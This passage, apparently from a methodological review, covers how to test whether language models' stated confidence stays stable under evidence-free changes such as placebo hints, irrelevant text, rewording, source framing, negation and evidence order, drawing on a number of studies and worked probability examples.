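These values of τ are based on confidence in guesses that may change from turn to turn. When the researchers instead measured confidence in the correct answer at every turn, τ was usually higher, as one might expect when the claim is fixed. In the city game, τ for stated confidence rose from 0.53 to 0.74 for Qwen2.5-72B but fell from 0.17 to −0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B.

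### Replacing a hint with a placebo

Zhang and colleagues continued the same conversation from a certain turn in two ways to separate the effect of new information from the effect of length. One version added the real next hint, and the other added a placebo question answered "Yes," such as "Is this a valid hint?" or "Are there roads in the city?" The placebo serves as an invariance test and the real hint as a sensitivity test of nearly the same form.

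Five measures, four models and two games make 40 comparisons. Real hints changed average confidence significantly in 27 of them, and placebos did so in 18. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two significant changes in 40. The table shows the average stated confidence with the direct request.

| Model | Game | Before | After a placebo | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Objects | 90.7% | 88.4% | 92.2% |
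| Llama 3.1 8B | Cities | 87.9% | 89.5% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Objects | 87.3% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Cities | 71.3% | 73.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Objects | 86.3% | 81.0% | 87.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cities | 68.9% | 67.8% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Objects | 77.9% | 81.3% | 87.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Cities | 76.4% | 73.1% | 82.7% |

Placebos lowered the average in five rows and raised it in three, so confidence did not generally rise with length. The average size of the shift was 2.8 points, compared with 5.2 points for real hints. A single confidence should fall from 86.3% to 81.0% only on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.68, and rise from 77.9% to 81.3% only on evidence with a ratio of 1.23. Confidence probably moved further in individual conversations than these averages show, because rises and falls cancel out.

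Real hints should not lower average confidence. A hint may rule out a particular guess, but a good reasoner can keep its old guess unless it finds a better one, so more information can't make its best guess less likely to be right on average. Yet real hints lowered average confidence in three rows, including a nine-point drop for Qwen2.5-7B in the city game.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that stated confidence is unstable, but their results are better when the model reasons before stating a number. In that case, all eight averages rose after a real hint, as they should, by 4.5 points on average, while placebos moved them up or down by 2.0 points. The model was still far too confident.

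Some of the placebos for the object game contain a little information. Learning that the object "could, in theory, be observed or detected" rules out some abstract ideas, so a small change in confidence after such a placebo isn't necessarily an error. A stricter test would use only placebos that are true of every possible answer.

### Whether an empty hint is evidence

Zhang and colleagues consider P(Sufficient) the best of the five measures, partly because it often falls after a placebo, a turn that adds no information. They take these falls, which are largest in the city game, as confirmation that the measure tracks evidence.

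| Model | P(Sufficient) before | After a placebo | After a real hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.2% | 45.9% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.3% | 3.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 20.0% | 45.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.0% | 53.2% | 52.0% |

These falls violate an invariance relation. Going from 14.3% to 3.0% divides the odds by 5.4, a larger change than the handbook's likelihood ratio of 3 would produce. The case for calling them violations is stronger for this particular measure because adding a true statement can never make sufficient information insufficient. If the hints so far are enough to establish that the city is Bogor, they are still enough after someone adds that the city has roads.

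The best defense of the falls in confidence is that an empty hint can be informative because of who gave it. Someone who knows the answer and wants to help would normally say something useful. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) showed that people reason this way, using a game about five hidden sticks. A contestant could see all five sticks but show a judge only one, and earned a reward for convincing the judge that the sticks' average length was above five inches. A six-inch stick was weak evidence for this claim. Judges who saw one and expected contestants to show their strongest evidence rated the claim at 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, since a contestant with a nine-inch stick would have shown it. Judges without this expectation rated it at 50.1.

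This defense doesn't fit the guessing game well. In the transcripts, the assistant asks the questions and the user answers them. When the assistant asks whether the city has roads, a user who knows the city can only say yes. The exchange is uninformative because of the question, which the assistant chose without being told the city.

A better defense relies on the rule that the game ends once the guesser has identified the answer, so any further turn implies that the earlier hints didn't settle it. But nobody told the models this rule, and real hints would imply the same thing. The other measures also don't support treating a placebo as evidence against the guess. After placebos in the city game, Qwen2.5-72B's P(True) rose from 52.0% to 66.6%, and the smaller Llama's rose from 73.6% to 85.4%.

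The last row of the table is also hard to explain under Zhang and colleagues' interpretation, because P(Sufficient) fell slightly more after a real hint than after a placebo. A simpler explanation for the falls is that the model partly judges whether the latest hint is sufficient, instead of judging all the hints together. A tester could check this by telling the model that software has inserted one exchange at random. The exchange would then provide no information about what anyone knows, so P(Sufficient) should stay the same. The results show that P(Sufficient) is valuable because it often separates useful hints from useless ones, but they don't show that it stays the same when the evidence is unchanged.

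### Unrelated text before the question

Placebo turns concern the subject of the question, but Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, used text that had nothing to do with it, such as Shakespeare's plays or an earlier, unrelated problem. Their test of stated confidence isolates the effect of this text unusually well because it holds the model's reasoning fixed. They took solutions Qwen3-32B had written to mathematics problems, cut off the last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was in each one, changing only the text in front of the problem.

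| Text in front of the problem | Top confidence for solutions written without added text | Top confidence for solutions written after long irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 41.2% |
| 128 irrelevant tokens | 68.0% | 48.2% |
| An unrelated earlier turn | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| 16,000 irrelevant tokens | 90.4% | 85.4% |

The figures are the shares of solutions that received the highest possible confidence. The reasoning was the same text each time, so longer thinking can't explain the rise down each column. Comparing the columns also gives a rough test of sensitivity, because solutions written after long irrelevant text tend to be shorter and contain less double-checking. The model gave these solutions top confidence less often. The difference between the columns was 21 percentage points with nothing in front of the problem, but five after 16,000 irrelevant tokens, so the extra text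 raised confidence and made it less informative. The shares don't show how far the average confidence moved, because a shift from 95% to 100% counts as much as one from 50% to 100%.

Irrelevant text also changes how much a model reasons. On olympiad mathematics problems, it reduced Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning from an average of 28,771 tokens to 16,415, and its accuracy from 74.5% to 67.8%. Gemini 3 Flash Preview used 12,927 tokens on difficult science questions, but only 3,334 when an unrelated problem came first. Its accuracy hardly changed, falling from 89.6% to 88.7%.

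Giving both runs the same token limit can't prevent this, because the models stopped before reaching the limit. Asking for more effort doesn't prevent it either. When the prompt demanded maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b still used about half as many tokens after irrelevant text as without it. A tester therefore has to report how long the model reasoned, or keep the reasoning the same in both runs, as Rodionov and colleagues did.

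The shorter reasoning may be a result of higher confidence. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B continue nearly finished solutions, it ended its reasoning within 64 tokens in 21% of cases with nothing added and in 46% after 16,000 irrelevant tokens. It also wrote "wait" and "maybe" less often after the irrelevant tokens. Both results are consistent with higher confidence leading to less checking, but the experiment doesn't establish whether higher confidence shortens the reasoning or the other way around.

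Unrelated conversation can do more damage than this. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) put randomly chosen chat histories in front of tasks in reasoning, document search, tool use and alignment. The average scores of seven reasoning models fell by 16% to 29%, with Gemini 2.5 Pro's falling from 77.8 to 62.5. These averages are harmonic means, which give extra weight to a model's worst results. Gemini's score fell from 74.8 to 40.0 on a test of serving retail customers with software tools, but only from 84.0 to 82.8 on a set of questions about several documents.

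Lee and colleagues also report that the models' token probabilities became more spread out as misleading text accumulated, which suggests less certainty. In the other experiment, top confidence rose. These results don't contradict each other, because the two experiments used different models, added different texts and measured different signals.

Models that process images have a similar weakness. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that irrelevant text reversed 17% to 36% of their answers, depending on the question set.

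### The model's own earlier answers

A real conversation also fills up with the model's own replies. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* tested their effect on stated confidence with four neutral follow-ups per question, such as "Can you elaborate on that in more detail?" Its control was the same question asked in five separate conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence fell by 0.032 over the five turns and by 0.004 over the separate conversations. For GPT-5.2 the changes were +0.007 and −0.006, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro they were +0.001 and +0.002.

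The control estimates the noise floor, but each result is based on only 15 questions. Confidence on factual and technical questions was already close to 100%, so it could hardly rise. Nearly all of the drop in Claude's confidence came from five open-ended questions, where it fell from about 87% to 78%. One of the follow-ups also asked what the model was most and least confident about, which prompts it to look for weaknesses.

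The study's calibration figures are harder to believe. Gemini's calibration error supposedly dropped from 0.33 to nearly zero between the first and second separate conversations. The model has no memory of the first conversation, so asking again in a new one shouldn't reduce the error.

The effect of an earlier answer may depend less on its length than on whose turn contains it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in their own answers than in identical ones from a user. When confidence was stated as a percentage, the difference averaged 18 percentage points, ranging from 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B to 35 for the larger Qwen3 model. A tester who pastes an answer into both runs therefore has to put it in the same speaker's turn, or this effect could easily exceed the drift the test is meant to measure.

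### When the added text contains arguments

Long conversations often change a model's opinions too, but the change counts as drift only if the added text gives no reason for it. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models to choose between a statement and its opposite, gave them a task, and asked again. In some tasks, another model argued with them for ten rounds about moral dilemmas or whether to answer a risky request. In others, they read political books or researched political figures on the web, and no one tried to persuade them.

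| Model | Changed after debate | After persuasion | After reading | After research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

An invariance relation doesn't apply to the first two columns, because debate and persuasion supply arguments. The rates may still be too high, but we can't judge that without knowing how good the arguments were. The last two columns look more like a test of length, but a book such as *The Conservative Mind* also contains arguments, even if its author never addresses the model. For some of the conservative books, reading more of the text changed more answers, which could be due to the added length or the additional arguments.

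Geng and colleagues tried to remove the relevant content by masking up to 200 of the sentences that software identified as closest in meaning to each survey question. Masking didn't consistently reduce the changes in answers. In this smaller experiment, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, both with no masking and with 200 sentences masked. They infer that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information about the topic.

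The inference is plausible, but the masking was light. A text of 80,000 words has roughly 4,000 sentences, so about 95% of the longest texts remained. A chapter on the dangers of state power may give a reader reason to change their mind about gun control even if it never mentions guns. Random variation can't explain all the changes, because reading generally moved the answers toward the politics of the book. To isolate the effect of length, the tester would need an equally long text with no political content, such as a bicycle repair manual.

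### The same facts in one message or in many

Length can also come from delivering information in pieces. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 tasks that fit in a single instruction and split them into parts. In one, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to have 60. The researchers compared three versions:

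- the original instruction in one message
- all the parts in one message, as a list
- one part per turn, with the model replying after each

Giving the model all the reworded parts as a list in one turn separates the effect of rewording from the effect of spreading the parts over turns. Across 15 models, performance with the list was 95.1% of performance with the original instruction. With one part per turn, it was 39% lower than with the original. Splitting a task into just two parts was enough to hurt performance in the two models tested this way.

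The models often proposed a full solution before they had all the facts, and then relied too much on it. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that performance on the mathematics tasks partly recovered when the model's earlier replies were removed from the conversation. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026), Liu, Zhu and colleagues instead attribute the loss to a misunderstanding of what the user wants. They improved performance by having another component rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), models that initially lost at least 31% recovered 75% to 100% of the gap after training.

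Laban and colleagues did not measure confidence, but the variation they found between runs matters for anyone who does. They ran each task ten times. When the parts came one by one, the score of a good run (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, a gap of about 30 points remained even at temperature zero. The noise floor of a long conversation can therefore be much higher than that of a single message. A tester can lower it by pasting the same intermediate replies into every run.

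Zhang and colleagues also compared formats when measuring confidence. They had a language model condense the hints of each guessing game into a sentence or two, which they then gave in a single prompt. Accuracy differed from that of the dialogue by less than one percentage point on average. One likely reason for the small difference is that the transcripts contained no earlier guesses for the model to rely on. Zhang and colleagues suggest another reason, that their games need no complicated arithmetic.

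Confidence changed much more than accuracy. In the city game, the summary lowered the smaller Llama's stated confidence from 87.3% to 72.8% and raised the larger Llama's from 80.6% to 87.7%. In the object game, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's P(Sufficient) from 63.1% to 13.2%. If the summaries preserved the hints, these are large violations. Similar accuracy suggests that the summaries lost little, though it doesn't prove that each one was complete.

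According to the paper's appendix, summaries make P(Sufficient) better calibrated in large models and worse in small ones. This is doubtful for Llama, because the figures for the two sizes seem to be swapped. With summaries of the object game, the larger Llama model's P(Sufficient) averaged 15% while its accuracy was 32%. That 17-point gap is hard to reconcile with the reported InfoECE of 0.10.

A summary also changes the wording and the number of turns at once. A list of the original hints in one message would separate the two effects, as it did for performance. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) writes the separation as a sum, and the same sum works for confidence:

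c(original) − c(turns) = [c(original) − c(list)] + [c(list) − c(turns)]

The first bracket measures the effect of rewording, and the second measures the effect of spreading the parts over several turns. These effects can have opposite signs. In that study, models answered questions with the help of a search system, and asking over several turns recovered some of what rewording had lost because the system could search again.

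### When lower confidence is the right response

Newer models still tend to do worse later in a conversation. *TurnWise* (2026) found that GPT-5 Chat did worse in multi-turn conversations than in single-turn ones. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 completed 74.7% of opening requests and 68.6% of second follow-ups. The follow-ups are different tasks from the opening requests, and the grading model isn't given all the earlier evidence, so the paper doesn't attribute the drop to the conversation itself.

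If a model's answers get worse as a conversation grows, its confidence in them should fall. An invariance test would count this as a failure, even though the lower number is an accurate warning to the user. Asking about one fixed claim, such as "How likely is it that the boy needs 5 hours?", removes the part of the drop that comes from giving worse answers. But lower confidence in that claim might still be justified if it reflects the model's less reliable reasoning in long conversations.

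The tester should therefore also measure accuracy in both runs. In the comparison of dialogues and summaries, accuracy stayed almost the same, so a change in accuracy can't justify the shifts of 7 to 15 points in stated confidence. Irrelevant text is worse, because it made several models less accurate on hard mathematics problems and made Qwen3-32B more confident in identical solutions.

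## Rephrasing the question or the evidence

A tester can also reword a conversation without making it longer or changing its content. The tester can reword any of four parts, but should change only one at a time.

| Part | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer in one sentence. | Keep your answer to a single sentence. |
| Question | Did the Suez Canal open in 1869? | Was 1869 the year the Suez Canal opened? |
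| Evidence | The handbook dates the opening to 1869. | According to the handbook, the canal opened in 1869. |
| Confidence request | How likely is this, from 0 to 100? | How likely is this, from 0 to 20? |

Xia and colleagues found that rewording the instruction hardly changed stated confidence, though their test was fairly easy. Rewording the other parts of the prompt needs more care. A reworded question may ask something slightly different, reworded evidence may be stronger or weaker, and a new confidence request may require converting between scales. Reworded evidence also has to replace the original rather than follow it, because some models treat a second wording as a second report.

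### How testers make and check paraphrases

People can write paraphrases by hand, but large tests need too many for that. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), for example, uses 30 paraphrases of every question and combines them with several wordings of the instruction.

One automatic way to paraphrase a text is round-trip translation, in which software translates it into another language and back. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used German to paraphrase a 62-statement political questionnaire this way. Five models' answers to the original and paraphrased statements correlated above 0.9. Yet the paraphrases raised four models' overall economic scores in English by 0.9 to 2.5 points, on a scale from −10 to 10. A correlation can't detect a shift that moves many answers in the same direction. The scores alone can't show whether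 the models overreacted to the wording or the translation changed the meaning, so the tester has to check the paraphrases separately.

One such check is two-way entailment, in which a classifier judges whether each text implies the other. "The canal opened in 1869" implies "The canal opened in the 1860s", but not the reverse, so this pair fails. Questions don't imply anything, so the tester has to turn them into statements first. The classifier can make mistakes, as with the "fresh, albeit terrible" movie review described earlier. Even a perfect classifier would accept "The canal opened as early as 1869" as equivalent to "The canal opened as late as 1869", although the first suggests that the canal opened earlier than expected and the second suggests that it opened later.

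A language model can judge the paraphrases instead. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write paraphrases of benchmark questions and judge them. A paraphrase passed if the expected answer stayed the same and no necessary information was lost. Across all the kinds of changes they tested, 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the crucial information. But this standard is too loose for tests of confidence, which also require the evidence to stay equally strong. A model that judges its own paraphrases may also miss the mistakes it made in writing them.

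Human review is slower, so it usually covers only a small sample. In *Brittlebench*, three experts labeled 35 examples per benchmark of each of the riskiest changes, such as typos and merged words. People also disagree about whether a piece of evidence makes a conclusion more or less likely, so they can hardly guarantee that two wordings have exactly the same strength. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, the author judged the direction of 20 short pieces of evidence without seeing the dataset's labels. He agreed with 17 labels, saw no effect in two cases and chose the opposite direction in one.

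### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener needn't respond to two wordings in the same way just because they are equivalent. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the options gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose the program that would save 200 people for certain. When the options gave the number of deaths, only 22% chose the same program, now described as one in which 400 people would die.

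These choices violate description invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same judgment. For probabilities, the principle follows from the axioms, which require logically equivalent claims to have the same probability.

In 2003 Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson replied that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent descriptions can be evidence. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it was once full, and listeners who hear the phrase infer that it used to be full. Shlomi Sher and McKenzie developed this idea in 2006 and called it information leakage.

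Suppose a model is 80% confident in the date 1869, which it got from a handbook. A user can describe the handbook as "right 80% of the time" or "wrong 20% of the time". Suppose users choose the second description 40% of the time when the handbook's date is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong, perhaps because some have doubts they don't mention. The second description then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and lowers confidence from 80% to 76%. The first has a ratio of 0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2 and raises confidence from 80% to 83%.

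Leakage can therefore justify a difference between wordings, but only if the model has reason to think that someone chose the wording and that the choice depends on whether the claim is true. The leakage also has to be strong enough to explain the size of the difference. In this example, it justifies odds 1.5 times as high after one description as after the other. A model that states 90% after one and 60% after the other has odds of 9 and 1.5, which differ by a factor of 6. That would be justified only if users' choice of words depended far more strongly on whether the claim is true.

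A tester can keep the wording from counting as evidence by having software pick it at random from several wordings with the same meaning, and saying so in a note in both prompts. Each wording is then equally likely whether or not the canal opened in 1869, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Without the note, the model may assume that a user chose the words. The note shouldn't list the alternatives, or the model would see every wording in every run.

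If confidence still differs between the wordings, leakage can't explain it. If the difference disappears, the model was probably treating the wording as a hint, though the note might also have made it more careful. The note doesn't help if the wordings differ in meaning, as "suggests" and "confirms" do.

### Something learned and something someone said

Rewording evidence can also change where it seems to come from. *Hearsay or Fact?* studied this using short descriptions of scenes, each with a conclusion that might be true, one update that strengthened the conclusion and one that weakened it. For example, wet ground and open umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a nearby water festival makes this less likely.

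The model received an update either after the words "Here is something else you learned" or after "Someone said that". It then stated the probability of the conclusion. The study covers 15 configurations, meaning combinations of a model and a way of running it, with 120 or 240 cases each. It measures the average movement in the expected direction:

movement = (probability after the strengthening update − probability after the weakening update) / 2

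The starting probability cancels out of this formula. With the "learned" wording, the movement ranged from 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points, so every model responded to evidence. The "someone said" wording reduced the movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. The study did not establish a reduction for the other two, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-4B.

An invariance test would count these reductions as failures, but that would be a mistake, because the two wordings give different sources. Suppose the update is that the handbook gives the date 1869. As before, the handbook does so with probability 0.9 if the date is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. Learning this raises confidence from 80% to 92%. Now suppose someone only said so, and people make this statement with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The probability of hearing it is

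- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the canal opened in 1869
- 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38 if it did not

The likelihood ratio is 0.74 / 0.38 = 1.95, so the correct confidence is 89%. If a speaker's statement were unrelated to the facts, confidence should stay at 80%. The valid relation is therefore an ordering in which confidence after the report should lie between the starting confidence and the confidence after learning that the statement is true, as long as people are more likely to make the statement when it is true.

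The two correct answers can be very different. In one case from the study, about two college football players, the weakening update was that the players were all ten years old. Gemma 4 26B went from 80% to 0% after "learning" this, which is reasonable. Hearing it from someone is a good reason to doubt the speaker and stay near 80%, but Gemma went up to 100% in that condition, which violates the ordering in the other direction.

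Reported updates moved the probability the wrong way more often than learned ones. In OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, 22% of reported updates and 16% of learned ones did so. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the figures were 12% and 9%. *Hearsay or Fact?* concludes that reporting affects the direction of the movement and also reduces its size. Noise may explain some of the additional reversals, because a smaller movement is easier to reverse by chance. When the study repeated the same prompt, OLMo-2's answers differed by 7.7 points on average and GPT-6.1 Sol's by 2.3.

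The models also didn't discount the two kinds of update equally. In OLMo-2, the rise after strengthening updates shrank from 14.4 to 4.7 points, while the fall after weakening updates stayed at about 25.6. In GPT-6.1 Sol, weakening updates lost more of their effect, and the fall shrank from 24.7 to 16.5 points. If a model only gave the speaker's reports less weight, both kinds of update should have lost some effect.

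The study can't show whether the models discounted reports by the right amount, because its dataset gives only the direction of each update. It also tested only one reported wording, and the "learned" wording implies that the update is true. For an invariance test, a tester could keep the source the same and compare "Someone said that the handbook gives 1869" with "The handbook gives 1869, according to someone".

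### Rewording the question

Experiments with reworded questions measure accuracy more often than stated confidence. The experiment by Matta and colleagues described earlier did measure stated confidence, but the model was so certain of nearly every answer that its confidence staying steady means little.

Accuracy results at least suggest which changes are risky. On six multiple-choice benchmarks in *Brittlebench*, the most harmful type of paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and at most 1.2 points for the open-weight models. Typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by 6 to 10 points for every model. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrases written by a language model may make questions easier by standardizing the language. Such paraphrases could make models look steadier than they would be with real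 users' questions.

*Brittlebench* also divides the variance in correctness into differences between questions and differences between wordings of the same question. Wording changes, including typos and added symbols, account for up to half of the variance for some models. Because the researchers ran each version only once, this share also includes random variation between runs.

The same method works for stated confidence, and repeated runs let us subtract the noise. Suppose a model's confidence in the 1869 date has a standard deviation of 8 points across many wordings, each run once, and 7 points across repeated runs of the same wording. The variance due to wording is then 8² − 7² = 15, which gives a standard deviation of 3.9 points. Without the repeated runs, the effect of wording would seem about twice as large as it is.

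Rewording can affect a model's stated confidence much more when it is meant to mislead the model. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, found that deliberate changes to a prompt, even subtle ones that preserve its meaning, can seriously distort stated confidence and often change the answers too.

### Changing the request for confidence

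*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested five models whose average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Asking for a percentage in a differently structured question shifted the results by less than 10 points for four of the models. Those shifts are small compared with the models' overconfidence, but the four could still fail an invariance test with a 3-point margin.

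A new request can also produce more replies with no readable number. The tester should compare only the questions with a readable number in both runs and report how many questions this excludes.

Changing the scale requires a conversion. If the lowest value l stands for no confidence and the highest value u for certainty, a stated value c becomes

(c − l) / (u − l)

On a scale from 60 to 100, a model that is 95% confident should state 98. If it states 95 out of habit, the converted value is 35/40 = 87.5%. A model that habitually states 90 would appear to drop from 90% to 75% confidence.

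Models do seem to favor values near the top of a confidence scale, even when the scale changes. Dai and Wang raised the scale's lowest value from 0 to 20, 40 and 60. Raising it to 20 had no significant effect on how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Raising it to 60 made this separation worse in all six models, because they kept choosing values near the top instead of spreading them over the new range. The middle 90% of Qwen3-30B's values covered only 3.1% of the scale.

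Unusual ranges caused other errors. On a scale from 3 to 38, between 9% and 21% of responses were clearly outside the range, depending on the model, and at least 58% were still multiples of five. Even lowering the top from 100 to 97 slightly reduced the quality of every model's confidence. These results show that the scale matters, but Dai and Wang did not report how far confidence moved on individual questions.

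*Hearsay or Fact?* tested a larger change by asking the model for five probability estimates, each with a weight, and using their weighted average as the model's probability. In principle, this average should match the model's answer when asked for a single estimate. For example, a reasoner that thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 90% or 70% should answer 80%.

The table shows the average movement in percentage points for six of the 15 configurations.

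| Model | Learned, one estimate | Someone said, one estimate | Learned, five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 19.9 | 22.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 18.9 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 24.2 | 24.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 16.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 20.0 | 15.2 | 6.3 |

For the two smallest models, the form of the request had a much larger effect than the apparent source of the evidence. OLMo-2's average update shrank partly because about 40% of updates moved the probability the wrong way, up from 16%. Part of the difference in other models may arise because a single estimate is closer to the model's most likely value than to its average. Using only the estimate with the highest weight reduced the loss for Qwen3-8B from 7.9 to 4.6 points, but didn't help OLMo-2.

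Asking for five estimates also made extreme answers less common. The share of probabilities at or below 5%, or at or above 95%, fell from 42% to 5% for OLMo-2 and from 25% to 14% for GPT-6.1 Sol. This leaves more room for confidence to rise or fall, which helps with the ceiling problem described earlier. But a tester who uses this request should first check that the model still responds properly to evidence.

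### Asking about the opposite claim

A tester can also replace "How likely is it that the canal opened in 1869?" with "How likely is it that the canal did not open in 1869?" The correct relation is no longer equality, since the two probabilities should add up to 1:

c(claim) + c(opposite) = 1

A model's stated confidence in a claim and its stated confidence in the claim's negation should add up to 1. If they add up to 1.2, at least one of them must be wrong by at least 0.1. This relation also catches a model that always states 90%, because its two answers add up to 1.8, but a model that always states 50% still passes.

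Freedman and Toni (2025) define this test for language models in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*. They average five responses to each question to reduce noise, and they allow a small deviation from 1.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) applied the relation to 160 texts, each of which had exactly one of three possible labels. For each text and label, they asked one question about whether the label applied and another about whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs. They measured Qwen3.8-27B's stated probabilities and the probabilities of its first answer token, without letting it reason first. They also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text.

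| Result | Qwen, stated | Qwen, first token | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.122 | 0.293 | 0.064 |
| Pairs more than 0.1 away from 1 | 11.9% | 66.5% | 19.0% |
| Pairs with both probabilities above 50% | 47 | 4 | 31 |
| Pairs with both probabilities below 50% | 10 | 196 | 1 |

Qwen's stated probabilities usually satisfied the relation, but the exceptions were large. About 70% of its stated values were either 5% or 95%. If the model states 5% for one question and 95% for the other, the sum is exactly 1, but if it states 95% for both, the sum is 1.9. The average of 0.122 therefore doesn't describe a typical pair. Stated and first-token probabilities also erred in opposite directions.

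There were only three labels, so "not X" meant the same as "Y or Z", and comparing their probabilities directly tests description invariance. The probabilities differed by 0.060 on average for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen's first token. Li and colleagues did not ask Qwen to state a probability for "Y or Z". They also used only one wording of each form, so part of the failure to add up to 1 may come from general sensitivity to wording rather than trouble with negation.

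The relation is easier to satisfy if the model can see its earlier answer. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) asked GPT-5 how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden each were to win certain states in the 2020 election. The sum of GPT-5's two probabilities for a state differed from 100% by an average of 0.004 percentage points, compared with 25 points for human participants. But these six questions came first in each session and GPT-5 could always see its last seven answers, so it could have subtracted its earlier answer from 100.

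GPT-5 was less consistent on other relations. In 18.8% of the questions about two results together, it rated the combination as more likely than one of the results alone, which cannot be true. A tester should ask about a claim and its opposite in separate conversations, but passing this test does not show that a model is consistent in other ways.

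## Changing the order of the evidence

A tester can also keep the wording of the evidence the same and change only the order in which the model reads it. Suppose a model states 80% confidence that the Suez Canal opened in 1869. It then reads the handbook and the letter from earlier sections, which are independent and have likelihood ratios of 3 and 2.

| Order | At the start | After one item | After both |
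|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook, then letter | 80% | 92.3% | 96.0% |
| Letter, then handbook | 80% | 88.9% | 96.0% |

The odds end at 24 in either order, because 4 × 3 × 2 = 4 × 2 × 3. The confidences after one item should differ, since the model has read different evidence by then. A reordering test therefore compares only the confidences stated after all the evidence.

The end point is also the same when the items depend on each other. For a claim C and two reports A and B,

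P(A | C) × P(B | A, C) = P(B | C) × P(A | B, C)

because both sides equal the probability of getting both reports if C is true. The same holds if C is false, so the likelihood ratio of the pair doesn't depend on which report came first. Take a newspaper article with a likelihood ratio of 4 and its reprint. Whichever the model reads first multiplies the odds by 4, and the other multiplies them by 1.

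### Exchangeability

Observations are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) gives the example of a clinical trial, where the order in which doctors record the patients does not affect the conclusion.

Exchangeable observations needn't be independent. If three journalists take the canal's date from the same register, an error in the register affects all three articles, but no order of the articles is more likely than another. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a reasoner who treats an endless sequence of observations as exchangeable must make the same predictions as one who thinks they come independently from a single unknown distribution and uses Bayes' rule to learn about that distribution.

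A reordering test should use reports that are exchangeable both if the claim is true and if it is false. The order then has a likelihood ratio of 1, so changing it is an evidence-free change.

### When the order can matter

The order of the evidence is informative when it shows how something developed. Temperature readings of 37, 38 and 39 degrees suggest that a patient's fever is getting worse, and the same readings in reverse suggest recovery. A tester can shuffle the readings without changing the evidence by attaching a time to each one, because the model can then reconstruct the sequence.

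A speaker's choice of order can also be evidence. Suppose a user quotes a handbook that gives 1869 and a newspaper that gives 1896, one of which is right. Suppose also that users put the source they trust more first, and that this source is right 60% of the time. Seeing the handbook first then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 in favor of 1869. A model that is 80% confident in 1869 from the contents alone should go up to 86% if the handbook comes first and down to 73% if the newspaper does. The tester can remove this information by shuffling the items with software and stating in both prompts that the order is random.

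Shuffling the items can change the evidence itself when one item corrects another. For example, "The previous report was a misprint" can refer to a different report after a shuffle. The tester can leave corrections out or have each one name the report it corrects. More generally, each item has to make sense on its own, or the model may reasonably read it differently in a new position.

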